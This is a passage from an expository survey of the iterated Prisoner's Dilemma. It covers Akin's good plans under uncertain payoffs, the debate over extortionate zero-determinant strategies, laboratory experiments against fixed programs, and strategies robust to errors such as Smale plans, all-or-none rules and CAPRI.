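The participants played many repeated games, with δ at either 1/2 or 3/4, so the experimenters could see how behaviour changed with experience. Experienced players rarely cooperated when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, as with R = 32 and δ = 1/2. When it could be, they did not always learn to cooperate, even if cooperation was also risk dominant. The thresholds for Grim and TFT are therefore best read as minimum requirements. At the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Grim sustains cooperation from δ = 1/2 but is risk dominant only from 3/5.

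In a later experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked participants to write down the strategies they wanted to use. Most answers were AllD, TFT or Grim. Grim and TFT have the lowest thresholds of the cooperative strategies in the table above. Participants could see each other's moves without error, so more forgiving strategies would have required more patience without correcting any mistakes.

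## What players know about each other

So far, both players have been assumed to have the same payoffs, T, R, P and S, which the 2013 theorem uses to test a strategy. But two people may value the same outcomes differently, and they may not know each other's payoffs. Each player then has to choose a strategy based on guesses about what the opponent wants.

### When the payoffs differ

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure a player's preferences from choices between lotteries. The zero point and unit of this scale are arbitrary, so we cannot tell whether a point is worth more to X than to Y. *What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* therefore gives X the payoffs T1, R1, P1 and S1 and Y the payoffs T2, R2, P2 and S2. Each set must satisfy the usual conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma.

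The definitions of Nash-type and good plans stay the same, with R2 as the cooperative payoff for Y and R1 for X. An agreeable plan other than Repeat is of Nash type if and only if

p3·(T2−R2)/(R2−S2) ≤ 1−p2 and p4·(T2−R2)/(R2−P2) ≤ 1−p2,

and good if and only if both inequalities are strict.

The test depends on Y's payoffs but not on X's, because X uses her plan to limit what Y can gain. The proof compares Y's average with R2, and X's plan enters only through the zero product, which contains no payoffs. Changing the zero point or the unit of Y's payoff scale doesn't change either fraction.

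Comparing the two players' scores is meaningless when their payoffs are in different units. A TFT player and her opponent still exploit each other equally often, but it no longer makes sense to call their average payoffs equal. An extortioner who wants three times her opponent's gain needs a common unit, such as money, and must know her opponent's payoffs exactly to enforce that ratio.

Suppose X believes that Y's payoffs are T2 = 5, R2 = 3, P2 = 1 and S2 = 0, but Y minds mutual defection less than X thinks. In the table, P2 is therefore above 1 and the other three payoffs are unchanged.

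| X's plan | P2 = 1 | P2 = 2 | P2 = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT (1,0,1,0) | good | good | good |
| (1,0.04,0.96,0.04) | good | good | good |
| (1,1/4,1,1/4) | good | good | neither |
| Generous TFT (1,1/3,1,1/3) | Nash type only | Nash type only | neither |
| WSLS (1,0,0,1) | Nash type only | neither | neither |

If P2 is 2, Y averages 3.5 by always defecting against WSLS. If P2 is 2.9, he averages 3.43 by always defecting against (1,1/4,1,1/4), because he earns almost as much when X retaliates as he would from mutual cooperation.

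### Choosing a plan without exact payoffs

Plans on the boundary, where one of the inequalities holds with equality, are useless to a player who has to estimate Y's payoffs. The equalizer (1,1/3,1,2/3) gives every opponent exactly 3 when T2 is 5. If T2 is 5.1, Y can average 3.05 by always defecting, so Y has a reason to defect. If T2 is 4.9, the plan is good. X can't tell which case she is in unless she knows Y's payoffs exactly, which is why Akin calls such plans "really unusable". The treaty Press proposed, in which each player uses an equalizer to hold the other's score at 3, has the same problem.

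Akin's solution is a plan with one small number in it:

(1, ε, 1−ε, ε).

X forgives a defection with probability ε, and she nearly always cooperates again after she defects and Y cooperates in the same round. Only the two replies from the 2013 proof need checking.

- If Y plays (0,1,1,1), mutual defection never occurs after the first round. The zero product becomes (1−ε)·v2 = (1−ε)·v3, so Y exploits X exactly as often as she exploits him. Those rounds bring him (T2+S2)/2 on average, which is less than R2 for any Prisoner's Dilemma that meets the usual conditions.
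- If Y always defects, X cooperates in a share ε of the rounds. He averages P2 + ε·(T2−P2), which is below R2 when ε < (R2−P2)/(T2−P2).

So X needs only a rough estimate of how far R2 lies along the way from P2 to T2. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it lies halfway, so any ε below 1/2 works. Raising P2 to 2 lowers the bound to 1/3, and raising it to 2.9 lowers the bound to 1/21, or about 0.048. An ε of 0.04 works in all three cases.

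Setting p3 = 1−ε rather than 1 matters when T2+S2 is close to 2R2. The fraction (T2−R2)/(R2−S2) is then just below 1, so a plan such as (1,ε,1,ε) could fail the first inequality.

A smaller ε slows recovery from mistakes. If both players use the strategy and one defects by accident, they need (3−2ε)/(2ε(1−ε)) rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation, which is about 7 rounds for ε = 1/4 and 38 for ε = 0.04. At ε = 0 the strategy is TFT, which requires no estimate but never recovers from the alternation between cd and dc. Against a player who always defects, a small ε loses little, because X averages 1−ε with the conventional payoffs.

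### Announced, inferred and hidden strategies

The guarantee behind a Nash-type plan holds against every opponent, whether or not the opponent knows the plan. If X and Y both use such plans and start by cooperating, they are in equilibrium even if neither knows what the other is doing. Even without knowing X's four probabilities, Y can choose a best reply if he knows that she uses a Nash-type plan and starts by cooperating. He can do no better than cooperate in every round.

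The plan does much less for a player who meets a defector. Suppose X uses (1,1/4,1,1/4), Y always defects, and neither knows the other's strategy. Y averages 2 and X averages 0.75. Y could average 3 by cooperating, but he can't learn this from the game if he always defects. He sees X cooperate a quarter of the time after both cd and dd. He would see the same thing from a player who cooperates a quarter of the time regardless of past moves, and always defecting is the best reply to that player.

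If X announces her plan and Y believes her, he can work out that cooperating earns him more points. Otherwise he has to find out by cooperating. In the first round he expects 0.75 points, compared with 2 from defecting. X then cooperates for certain, so he gets 3 points in every later round if he keeps cooperating. After three rounds he expects a total of 6.75, compared with 6 from defecting. Against the random player, three rounds of cooperating would leave him 3.75 points worse off than defecting.

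If X's probabilities of cooperating are all positive, Y can learn them by returning to each outcome as often as he likes and counting her responses. A Grim player responds to Y's first defection by defecting forever, so Y can't return to mutual cooperation and test her again, or distinguish her from someone who has decided to defect for good. Grim therefore depends on Y knowing or guessing the plan before he defects.

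How quickly Y can learn X's plan also depends on how much her responses differ. If X uses (1,0.04,0.96,0.04), she cooperates 96% of the time after she defected and Y cooperated, and 4% of the time after Y defected, so Y can notice the pattern within a few rounds. Measuring a probability accurately takes much longer. To estimate p2 = 1/4 with a standard error of 0.05, Y needs about 75 rounds that follow a cd outcome.

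Neither an announcement nor past play proves that X will keep to her plan. Akin notes that people playing the game can "change horses mid-stream", and much then depends on which player expects the other to change.

### The case that an adapting player must give in

If X could publicly commit to a plan, a good plan wouldn't be her best choice. Y's best reply to the extortioner's plan (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) is to always cooperate, which gives X 3.73 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

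Press and Dyson advise X to judge her opponent, Y, first. If Y is an evolutionary player, who only adjusts his play to raise his own score, she should leave her fixed strategy running unattended. If he has a theory of mind, that is, he credits her with a strategy she can change, she should watch for signs that he is refusing her terms. She can then lower the extortion factor χ, perhaps as far as 1. In a commentary on the paper, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to the word "evolutionary", because such a player adapts, whereas evolution requires a population.

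Press and Dyson had only numerical evidence that an adapting player always ends up cooperating fully. Jing Chen and Aleksey Zinger later proved it for long-run averages, and Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2022), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, extended the proof to discounted payoffs. They first posted this result in 2021. It concerns ZD strategies with a positive slope, which include extortioners and compliers, and it needs two conditions:

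- T+S > 2P
- δ > (T−R)/(T−P) and δ > (P−S)/(R−S)

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 the first condition holds, since 5 is more than 2, and δ must exceed 1/2.

In their model, Y moves from one memory-one strategy to another, always to one with a higher payoff, until no improvement is left. Every such path ends with Y cooperating in every round. Because they define a path so that it can stop only at a best reply, this theorem alone would allow Y to make large changes in strategy to get past points where no small change raises his payoff. The more useful result, in the proof, is that raising any of Y's four response probabilities never lowers his payoff, wherever he starts, so he can't get stuck by changing those four in small steps. Only a more cooperative first move can lower his payoff at some stages, and it too raises his payoff once the other four probabilities have stopped rising.

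When the two players' payoffs lie on a line with a positive slope, they rise and fall together, so Y gains whenever their sum goes up. Mutual cooperation gives the largest sum, 2R, and a round in which one player exploits the other gives T+S. If T+S is below 2P, the first steps away from mutual defection lower the sum and therefore Y's payoff.

This theorem supports extortioners and compliers equally. An adapting Y ends up cooperating with either, but gets 3 against a complier and only 1.91 against an extortioner.

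### Holding out against an extortioner

Akin's advice to answer an extortioner, X, with a good plan assumes that both players will eventually recognise each other's plans. Once they do, X's threat to keep extorting is not credible, because she could get an average payoff of 3 by switching to an agreeable plan.

The table shows what X gets from different extortion factors if Y gives in, and if he holds out with the complier (1,1/8,1,1/4).

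| X's extortion factor χ | Y always cooperates (X, Y) | Y holds out with the complier (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.31, 2.54 | 2.5, 2 |
| 2 | 3.5, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.2, 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.94, 1.59 | 2.11, 1.22 |

Extortion raises X's payoff in the first column of results and lowers it in the second. If she is convinced that Y won't change strategy, her best choice is to stop extorting.

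Y has the same problem. If he is convinced that X won't move, he does better by giving in, since at a factor of 3 he gets 1.91 that way and 1.4 by holding out. Each player's threat hurts the player who carries it out, so the credibility argument applies to both. Akin can point out that X loses more by holding out, 0.8 points a round against Y's 0.51, but the players can't settle the matter by comparing losses if their units aren't comparable.

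Holding out benefits Y only if it changes what X does. If X gives way after 100 rounds, Y has lost about 51 points compared with giving in at once, but he recovers them in the next 47 rounds because he then gets 3 points per round instead of 1.91. Resisting for any finite time doesn't lower Y's long-run average payoff, and waiting for him to tire doesn't lower X's, so long-run averages give neither player a reason to yield first.

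Press and Dyson's argument is strongest when X can't change her strategy, for example because she is a program or an institution with fixed rules, and Y knows it. Akin's is strongest when both players can change theirs and Y can make his own commitment convincing. Both results are about fixed plans, so they don't show which player will commit first.

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, worked out Akin's side of the argument formally. They call a strategy unbending if an extortioner playing against it always earns less when she raises her extortion factor, and if her payoff doesn't depend on φ, the parameter that sets how strongly she reacts to each outcome. An extortioner who adjusts her plan to earn more then lowers her extortion factor towards 1, where both players earn the same. All ZD strategies with an anchor above P and a slope between 0 and 1 are unbending. So is (1,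 0.5217, 0, 0.121), the best Markov strategy in the 2017 tournament of Harper and colleagues. An unbending strategy doesn't have to be good, since its anchor can be below R.

Chen and Fu hold the unbending player's strategy fixed and let the extortioner learn, reversing the roles in Press and Dyson's set-up. In a further model both players can learn at different speeds, ranging from the case where only the extortioner learns to the case where only the unbending player does. Between these extremes, they found that an unbending player who learned fast could still bring about cooperation, as long as he remained partly unbending.

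They also found that extortion can backfire when T + S < 2P. Take T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which being exploited brings a large loss. An extortioner with a factor of 2 who meets WSLS averages −0.45, while her opponent averages −0.23. She still enforces the 2-to-1 relation, but here it makes her lose twice as much as her opponent. With such payoffs, extortionate plans violate p2 + p3 ≤ 1, the condition given earlier for plans that never lose to an opponent.

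### People against fixed programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, the conventional values in units of ten cents. The students didn't know how long the game would last. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, they were told only that they were "matched with an opponent with whom they will interact for many rounds". They weren't told that the opponent was a program.

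Each program used one ZD strategy throughout. Both generous programs were compliers, and their plans pass Akin's test for good plans. The last two columns are in cents per round.

| Program | First move and plan | Students | If the student always cooperated (program, student) | What the program earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | d, (0.692, 0, 0.538, 0) | 16 | 37.3, 19.1 | 19.2 |
| Mild extortion | d, (0.857, 0, 0.786, 0) | 14 | 33.1, 25.4 | 20.8 |
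| Mild generosity | c, (1, 0.077, 1, 0.154) | 14 | 30, 30 | 23.5 |
| Strong generosity | c, (1, 0.182, 1, 0.364) | 16 | 30, 30 | 23.7 |

As the theory predicts, the extortionate programs scored higher than the students they played, and the generous programs scored lower. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated in 68% of rounds against the generous programs and in 34% against the extortionate ones. Excluding the 10-euro show-up fee, students earned about 28 cents a round against the strongly generous program and 13 cents against the strongly extortionate one.

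The gap widened during the game. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% to 76%. Cooperation with the extortionate programs rose from 30% to 40%, which was not statistically significant. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students who faced extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those who faced generous ones.

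Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as punishment. A student who cooperated ten percentage points less often against strong extortion reduced the program's payoff by 2.9 cents a round and his own by 1.1 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. The generous programs were just as random as the extortionate ones and rewarded cooperation at similar rates, so difficulty in learning can't easily explain the gap on its own.

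However, a habit of reciprocating could explain much of the difference, whether or not the students meant to punish anyone. They cooperated after 81% of the programs' cooperative moves and 22% of their defections, which is close to TFT. A strict TFT player ends in permanent mutual defection against one of these extortionate programs, since neither side cooperates again after dd, and in permanent cooperation against one of the generous programs.

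### When extortion did better

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) suspected that 60 rounds had been too few and that people treat a machine differently from a person. They tested 256 students at Zhejiang University, in eight groups of 32, using the strong extortion and strong generosity programs from 2014. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, converted into cash at the end.

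Half of the students played for 500 rounds and half for 60, after which the game ended with probability 0.1 in each further round. The experimenters told half of the students that their opponent was a fixed computer program and the others only that their opponent was fixed. Everyone had pen and paper to record the moves.

| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Told that it was a program | no significant difference | extortion earned more |
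| Told only of a "fixed opponent" | generosity earned more | generosity earned more |

Extortion earned more than generosity only when play was long and people knew their opponent was a machine. In that case, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 a round and the generous one 2.26. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than 3, which no generous program could do. The relations that the programs enforce between the two players' payoffs imply that the students averaged about 1.65 against extortion and 2.75 against generosity.

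These students cooperated about equally often with the two programs, in 68% and 65% of rounds. Their cooperation against extortion rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. Cooperation declined over time among those who played 500 rounds without knowing that the extortioner was a program. Additional rounds therefore helped extortion only when people knew they were playing a program.

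This fits Press and Dyson's account of an opponent who has gone to lunch and left a fixed strategy running, because refusing a program can't persuade it to offer more. Wang and colleagues couldn't separate this explanation from the possibility that people don't expect fairness from a machine. They leave open whether a human opponent known to use a fixed strategy would have had the same effect. Even in the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, well below the 3.73 it would have earned from full cooperation, and some students never learned to cooperate or chose not to.

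None of these programs could respond to resistance, so the experiments can't test Akin's prediction that an extortioner will give way. Studies in which people play each other come closer to testing it. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, pairs played 49 rounds, and some players could win a 10-euro bonus for earning more than their partner. The partners often defected in response to extortion, which reduced their own earnings, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative in the last 19 rounds. Not counting the bonus, they earned less than the generous players in the treatment without one. The bonus gave the extortioners a reason to hold out that the players in Akin's argument lack.

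Power over the opponent can also make extortion profitable. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, also from 2016, includes a treatment in which the stronger player could replace a partner, who therefore had much less to gain by resisting. The 13 strong players who extorted their partners earned 27.1 cents a round, while those partners earned 16.1. The 16 strong players who did not extort earned 22.1 cents.

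D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort others in repeated social dilemmas. These attempts succeeded only in games where extortionate strategies were part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, they led to a breakdown of cooperation.

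## Longer memory and errors, from 2017

The results so far assume that players make every move they intend and see every move correctly. In practice, players sometimes make the wrong move or mistake cooperation for defection. How much a mistake lowers payoffs depends on how soon the players return to cooperation, and good strategies differ widely in how long this takes.

### One mistaken defection

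When Y defects once by accident, two Grim players never cooperate again and two TFT players alternate between cd and dc. If both players instead use a plan of the form (1,p2,1,p4) with p2 above zero, they return to cooperation.

After cd, Y cooperates because p3 = 1, and X cooperates with probability p2, so the next round is cc with probability p2 and dc otherwise. After dc the roles are reversed, and the chance of cc is again p2. The players therefore take 1/p2 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation. They never both defect during the recovery unless one of them makes another mistake, so p4 matters only in that case.

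In each round of cd or dc the players get 5 points between them instead of 6, so the pair loses 1/p2 points on average after a mistake. With p3 = 1 and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a good plan must have p2 below 1/3, so players who use one need more than three rounds on average to recover.

The last column gives each player's long-run average when every move has a 1% chance of coming out as its opposite.

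| Both use | Average rounds to recover | Average with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Grim (1,0,0,0) | never | 1.04 |
| TFT (1,0,1,0) | never | 2.25 |
| Complier (1,1/8,1,1/4) | 8 | 2.93 |
| WSLS (1,0,0,1) | 2 | 2.95 |
| (1,1/4,1,1/4) | 4 | 2.96 |
| Generous TFT (1,1/3,1,1/3) | 3 | 2.97 |

Generosity also helped in the large tournaments that Glynatsi and colleagues ran. In the roughly 1,150 tournaments with error rates of up to 10%, DBS had the best median rank. This program models how its opponent usually responds and treats an isolated departure as a mistake.

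### When mistakes never stop

If each move goes wrong with probability ε, a player who intends to cooperate with probability p cooperates with probability ε + (1−2ε)·p. With ε = 0.01, nobody can cooperate after cc with a probability above 0.99, so no plan is agreeable. If v1 were 1, X would keep leaving mutual cooperation without ever returning to it, and the zero product, which contains the term (1−p1)·v1, could not equal zero. Two players therefore can't average exactly 3 each, and no Markov plan meets the 2013 definition of a good plan.

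If mistakes never stop, many plans that pass the 2013 test also stop being best replies to themselves, because retaliating after a mistake gives X a slightly lower payoff than forgiving, and the repeated losses reduce her long-run average. Suppose Y uses (1,1/4,1,1/4) and 1% of moves go wrong. X averages 2.961 if she uses the same plan and 2.968 if she always tries to cooperate. Selection therefore slightly favours unconditional cooperators in a population using Y's plan, whereas without errors their numbers change only by chance.

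The possible gain from switching strategies shrinks as errors become rarer. Glynatsi and colleagues proved this for strategies that respond to the opponent's last n moves. Almost all such strategies that sustain cooperation without errors remain approximate equilibria when errors are rare enough.

Some strategies still form exact equilibria. If 2R > T+P and errors are rare enough, a WSLS player strictly prefers the move her strategy prescribes after every outcome. With the payoffs T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, 2R equals T+P, and errors make defection the better reply to WSLS. At an error rate of 1%, a player who always tries to defect averages 2.985 against WSLS, while two WSLS players average 2.951.

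An equalizer also works, because it leaves the opponent indifferent between all replies. In the donation game with benefit b and cost c, Y's cooperation raises X's chance of cooperating in the next round by (1−x)·(1−2ε) if X uses (1,x,1,x). Y is indifferent when this increase is worth c to him, so

x = 1 − c/(b·(1−2ε)).

For b = 3 and c = 1, x falls from 0.667 without errors to 0.660 with an error rate of 1%.

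### Misread moves

Players can also misread each other's moves. *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (Mamiya and Ichinose, 2019) models this by giving each player a private signal about the other's move, which is wrong with probability η. A player's payoff depends only on her own move and her signal, so it gives her no further information. After cc, X uses p1 if her signal is correct and p2 if it is wrong. The zero product still holds if each entry of her plan is replaced by the corresponding mixture. Because of these errors, if X punishes defection, she sometimes punishes a cooperator.

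ZD strategies can still force a linear relation between the players' payoffs when players sometimes misread moves. Mamiya and Ichinose found that the only other strategies that do so are unconditional ones, which cooperate with the same probability in every round. TFT no longer keeps the payoffs equal. In their example, b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and players misread one move in ten. Against an opponent who always cooperates, a TFT player gets 0.90 and the opponent gets 0.73, because the TFT player retaliates against defections that never happened.

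Extortion also becomes less secure. With the same payoffs and error rate, Mamiya and Ichinose give a strategy whose user gains fifteen times as much as her opponent, measured from a baseline of 0.25. Mutual defection gives each player only 0.15, so both can end up below the baseline, and she then falls fifteen times as far below it as he does. If the opponent always defects, he gets 0.24 and she gets 0.11.

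Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021), in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*, calculated how much errors narrow the range of these strategies. The table applies their formulas to expected payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The last column gives the highest anchor for a strategy whose user falls twice as far below the anchor as the opponent does when payoffs are below it.

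| Chance of misreading a move | Opponent's averages that an equalizer can fix | Highest anchor with a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 1.01 to 2.98 | 2.93 |
| 5% | 1.06 to 2.89 | 2.61 |
| 10% | 1.13 to 2.75 | 2.13 |
| 20% | 1.33 to 2.33 | none |

Equalizers don't exist at error rates above 28.6%. At an error rate of 1%, the most generous equalizer is about (1, 0.317, 1, 0.659), compared with (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3) without errors. Two players who use it get 2.98 each and are in exact equilibrium. Two compliers with an anchor of 2.93 get 2.93 each, but either could get 2.97 by switching to always cooperating.

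Equalizers are therefore the natural replacement for good plans when players keep misreading each other, but a player using one must know the exact error rate as well as the opponent's payoffs. Players must also be more patient when errors are more common. In a donation game with b = 3c, Mamiya and colleagues found that equalizers require a discount factor of at least 0.33 without errors, 0.42 at an error rate of 10% and 0.83 at 30%.

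### Smale's running averages

A player who remembers more than one round can judge a defection by what came before it. Under Smale's 1980 proposal, she responds to the two players' average payoffs so far, so she needs to remember only two running totals and the number of rounds. Most game theorists ignored the idea. Akin compared it with Markov plans in 2017, after the mathematician Mike Shub drew his attention to it.

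A graph can show X's average payoff so far on the horizontal axis and Y's on the vertical axis. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the point given by these two averages always lies in the four-sided region with corners (0,5), (3,3), (5,0) and (1,1). X draws a line through the region, defects when the point is above it and cooperates when the point is below it.

The next round's payoffs are (5,0) or (1,1) if X defects, and (3,3) or (0,5) if she cooperates. Suppose (5,0) and (1,1) lie on or below the line and the other two lie on or above it. Then X's response always moves the average towards the line, or at least no further away. Whatever Y does, the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/N after N rounds, so X forces a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs without randomizing.

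For protection, X needs a line through (3,3) with a slope above 0 and at most 1, and she must defect everywhere above it. Y averages at least 3 on or below such a line only at (3,3), so Y can average 3 only if X does too. X must also cooperate at (3,3), or cooperation would never start. A slope strictly between 0 and 1 gives Smale's version of a complier, a horizontal line gives an equalizer, and a line through (1,1) with a slope between 0 and 1 gives an extortioner. If a complier with slope 1/2 meets an extortioner with a factor of 3, the complier's average tends to 1.4 and the extortioner's to 2.2, as with the corresponding Markov plans.

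With slope 1/2, X can follow the rule by adding up how many points each player has fallen short of 3 per round and defecting while Y's shortfall is less than half of hers. If Y defects by accident after a long run of cooperation, X is 3 points short and Y is 2 points ahead. X defects in the next round, while Y, who uses the same rule, cooperates. Both are then 1 point short and cooperate again. The players recover in two rounds, whereas two users of the Markov complier (1,1/8,1,1/4) need eight on average. If Y keeps defecting instead, X defects four times before she cooperates again.

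The protection survives occasional slips by X, because defecting 99% of the time above the line still pulls the average down. Shared losses also make her more tolerant. Once both players are at least 7 points short, Y can exploit X once and his shortfall will still be at least half of hers, so she doesn't retaliate. If 1% of moves go wrong, two such players end up averaging 2.99 each, more than any pair in the earlier table. Y can exploit X's tolerance by occasionally defecting on purpose, which gains him about 0.003 a round.

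The drawback is that old payoffs always count as much as recent ones. If X exploited Y in the first hundred rounds, Y can later exploit X 115 times in a row before X responds.

Akin also proved a version of the folk theorem for Smale's strategies and examined how they recover cooperation. Akin calls a Smale plan generous if its player cooperates whenever they are not behind and also when the two players' average payoffs are nearly equal. If both players use generous Smale plans, their average payoffs converge to 3, essentially as Smale had proved. If one player uses a generous Smale plan and the other a generous Markov plan, Akin could prove a return to permanent cooperation only under extra conditions, including that the Smale plan's cooperation zone is convex.

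### All or none

*Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (2017), by Christian Hilbe, Luis Martinez-Vaquero, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Martin Nowak, starts from properties that a robust cooperative strategy should have. Players who use it should keep cooperating with each other, punish a defection for several rounds, and return to cooperation after a mistake. These properties lead to the all-or-none strategies, in which a player cooperates only if both players made the same move in each of the last k rounds. For k = 1 this is WSLS.

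A defection by Y therefore brings k rounds of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again. Y gains T−R once and loses R−P in each of the k rounds, so he has no reason to defect if

T−R ≤ k·(R−P).

In the donation game, k rounds of punishment are enough to make defection unprofitable if b/c ≥ (k+1)/k. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector gains 2 and then loses 2k, so two rounds of punishment make defection unprofitable, while the single round used by WSLS only cancels the gain. Against k = 2, an opponent who always defects averages 7/3 per round, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

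Two players using the k = 2 rule form an exact equilibrium when errors are rare, because following the rule is strictly better than deviating after every history. But a mistaken defection lowers their combined payoff by 9 points, compared with an average of 4 for two players using (1,1/4,1,1/4).

### Reacting to the opponent's last n moves

With two rounds of memory there are 16 possible histories and 65,536 deterministic strategies, too many to check by hand. Glynatsi and colleagues made the problem manageable by studying reactive-n strategies, which depend only on the opponent's last n moves.

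If X uses such a strategy, her behaviour depends only on Y's own moves, so he gains nothing by keeping track of hers. Glynatsi and colleagues proved that whatever strategy Y uses, he can replace it with a self-reactive strategy, which responds only to his own last n moves, and both players will get the same payoffs as before. At least one deterministic self-reactive strategy is always a best reply to X's strategy, so checking 16 strategies for n = 2, or 256 for n = 3, is enough to find one.

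A player using a deterministic self-reactive strategy ends up repeating a fixed cycle of moves, whatever the opponent does. In the donation game the payoff from a cycle is easy to work out. If Y defects in a share d of the rounds and X cooperates in an average share m of them, Y gets m·b − (1−d)·c per round. This is no more than b−c, the payoff of mutual cooperation, when

m ≤ 1 − d·c/b.

The table lists every cycle that needs testing for n = 3, with the limits for b = 3 and c = 1. X must also cooperate with certainty when Y has cooperated in every round X remembers.

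| Cycle that Y repeats | Y's share of defections | Limit on X's average cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| d | 1 | 2/3 |
| cd | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| ccd | 1/3 | 8/9 |
| cdd | 2/3 | 7/9 |
| ccdd | 1/2 | 5/6 |

For n = 2, only the cycles d and cd need testing. A reactive-2 strategy gives X's probabilities of cooperating after Y's last two moves were cc, cd, dc and dd, with the older move first. To sustain cooperation, the second and third probabilities must add up to at most 2 − c/b, and the fourth must be at most 1 − c/b. Tit-for-Two-Tats, (1,1,1,0), punishes only two defections in a row. It fails because its second and third probabilities add up to 2. Y can alternate between cooperating and defecting without being punished, averaging 2.5 when b = 3 and c = 1, compared with 2 under mutual cooperation.

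By contrast, the strategy (1,1,2/3,2/3) meets both conditions exactly. It is generous TFT with a delay, since X responds to what Y did two rounds ago. Strategies like this, suitably adjusted, can sustain cooperation when errors persist. Glynatsi and colleagues proved that certain equalizers remain equilibria at a positive error rate in the donation game. For n = 1, generous TFT is the only such strategy, and for longer memories there are variants that punish with a delay. It is not known whether other reactive strategies can do the same. In other Prisoner's Dilemmas, there are more conditions to check.

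The rule becomes simpler for players who only count how often the opponent defected in the last n rounds. After k defections, a player may cooperate with probability at most

1 − (k/n)·(c/b).

With n = 3 and b = 3c, each remembered defection lowers the limit by 1/9. The limit applies for every n in the donation game, and no opponent can get around it by remembering more rounds.

Glynatsi and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 players, all initially defectors, in the donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5. Rare mutants drew each cooperation probability at random between 0 and 1. In each of twenty runs, the strategy that resisted the most mutants followed the pattern of the conditions above. Cooperation was high only when strategies that sustain cooperation in equilibrium, or come close to doing so, were common. Longer memory raised cooperation for reactive strategies, but much less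 for those that only count defections.

The timing of punishment also mattered, although the equilibrium conditions treat cd and dc alike. The successful reactive-2 players were more likely to defect after cd than after dc, so they punished a defection at once. Random mutation never produces a player who cooperates with probability exactly 1 after full cooperation, and among players who cooperate with a probability such as 0.99, those who punish immediately resist invaders better.

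Longer memory can help in a population even though, by the 2012 result, a fixed Markov plan gives its opponent no reason to remember more, because a population contains many opponents. If b/c is high enough, strategies that sustain cooperation outnumber those that sustain defection, and their advantage grows with n, so random mutants are more likely to land near one. Stewart and Plotkin (2016) similarly found, in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, that longer memory gives players more ways to stabilize cooperation in public-goods games with any number of players, especially in small groups.

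### Friendly rivals

Without errors, a TFT or Grim player cooperates fully with her own kind and is never outscored in the long run. With errors, she needs to forgive a slip without letting a deliberate defector get ahead, and she can't see which she is facing. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call a strategy that manages this a friendly rival. They require two things:

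- When both players use it, the share of mutual cooperation tends to 1 as errors become rarer.
- Without errors, no opponent can average more than its user, whatever happened at the start.

No Markov plan meets both requirements. A plan that nobody can outscore has p4 = 0 and p2 + p3 ≤ 1, so two players who use it leave mutual defection only by mistake. A single mistake in a run of either dd or cc produces cd or dc. With one round of memory the players can't tell which run came before, so their chance of ending in cc is the same in both cases. For that chance to be 1, play must never move from cd to dd, which requires p3 = 1 and therefore p2 = 0. That plan is TFT, but two TFT players need another mistake to get from cd to cc.

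Murase and Baek found that 8 of the 65,536 deterministic strategies with two rounds of memory are friendly rivals. For three rounds, a supercomputer search found 7,018,265,885,034 friendly rivals among about 1.84×10^19 strategies, or roughly one in 2.6 million. When errors are rare, about 4.26 trillion of these also earn more than an unconditional cooperator (AllC) when they play against one, which protects a population against the drift towards AllC that lets defectors invade.

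Murase and Baek picked out one strategy that people can describe in words, CAPRI. Its user follows five rules:

1. **C**ooperate after three rounds of mutual cooperation.
2. **A**ccept punishment after defecting by mistake, and keep cooperating.
3. **P**unish an opponent who breaks mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again.
4. **R**ecover cooperation if either player cooperates during a run of mutual defection.
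5. **D**efect in all other cases.

If Y defects by mistake, the outcomes run cc, cd, dc, cc. Y accepts X's single defection as punishment and keeps cooperating, whereas a TFT player would defect in return. A CAPRI player keeps defecting if her opponent doesn't punish her mistake, so she exploits AllC.

These rules require three rounds of memory. If X remembered only two, she would have to cooperate after cd followed by dc, to stop punishing Y, and after dc followed by cd, when she has made a mistake and accepted punishment. Y could exploit this by repeating the cycle cooperate, defect, defect. X would defect in the first round of each cycle and cooperate in the other two, so Y would average 10/3 and X 5/3.

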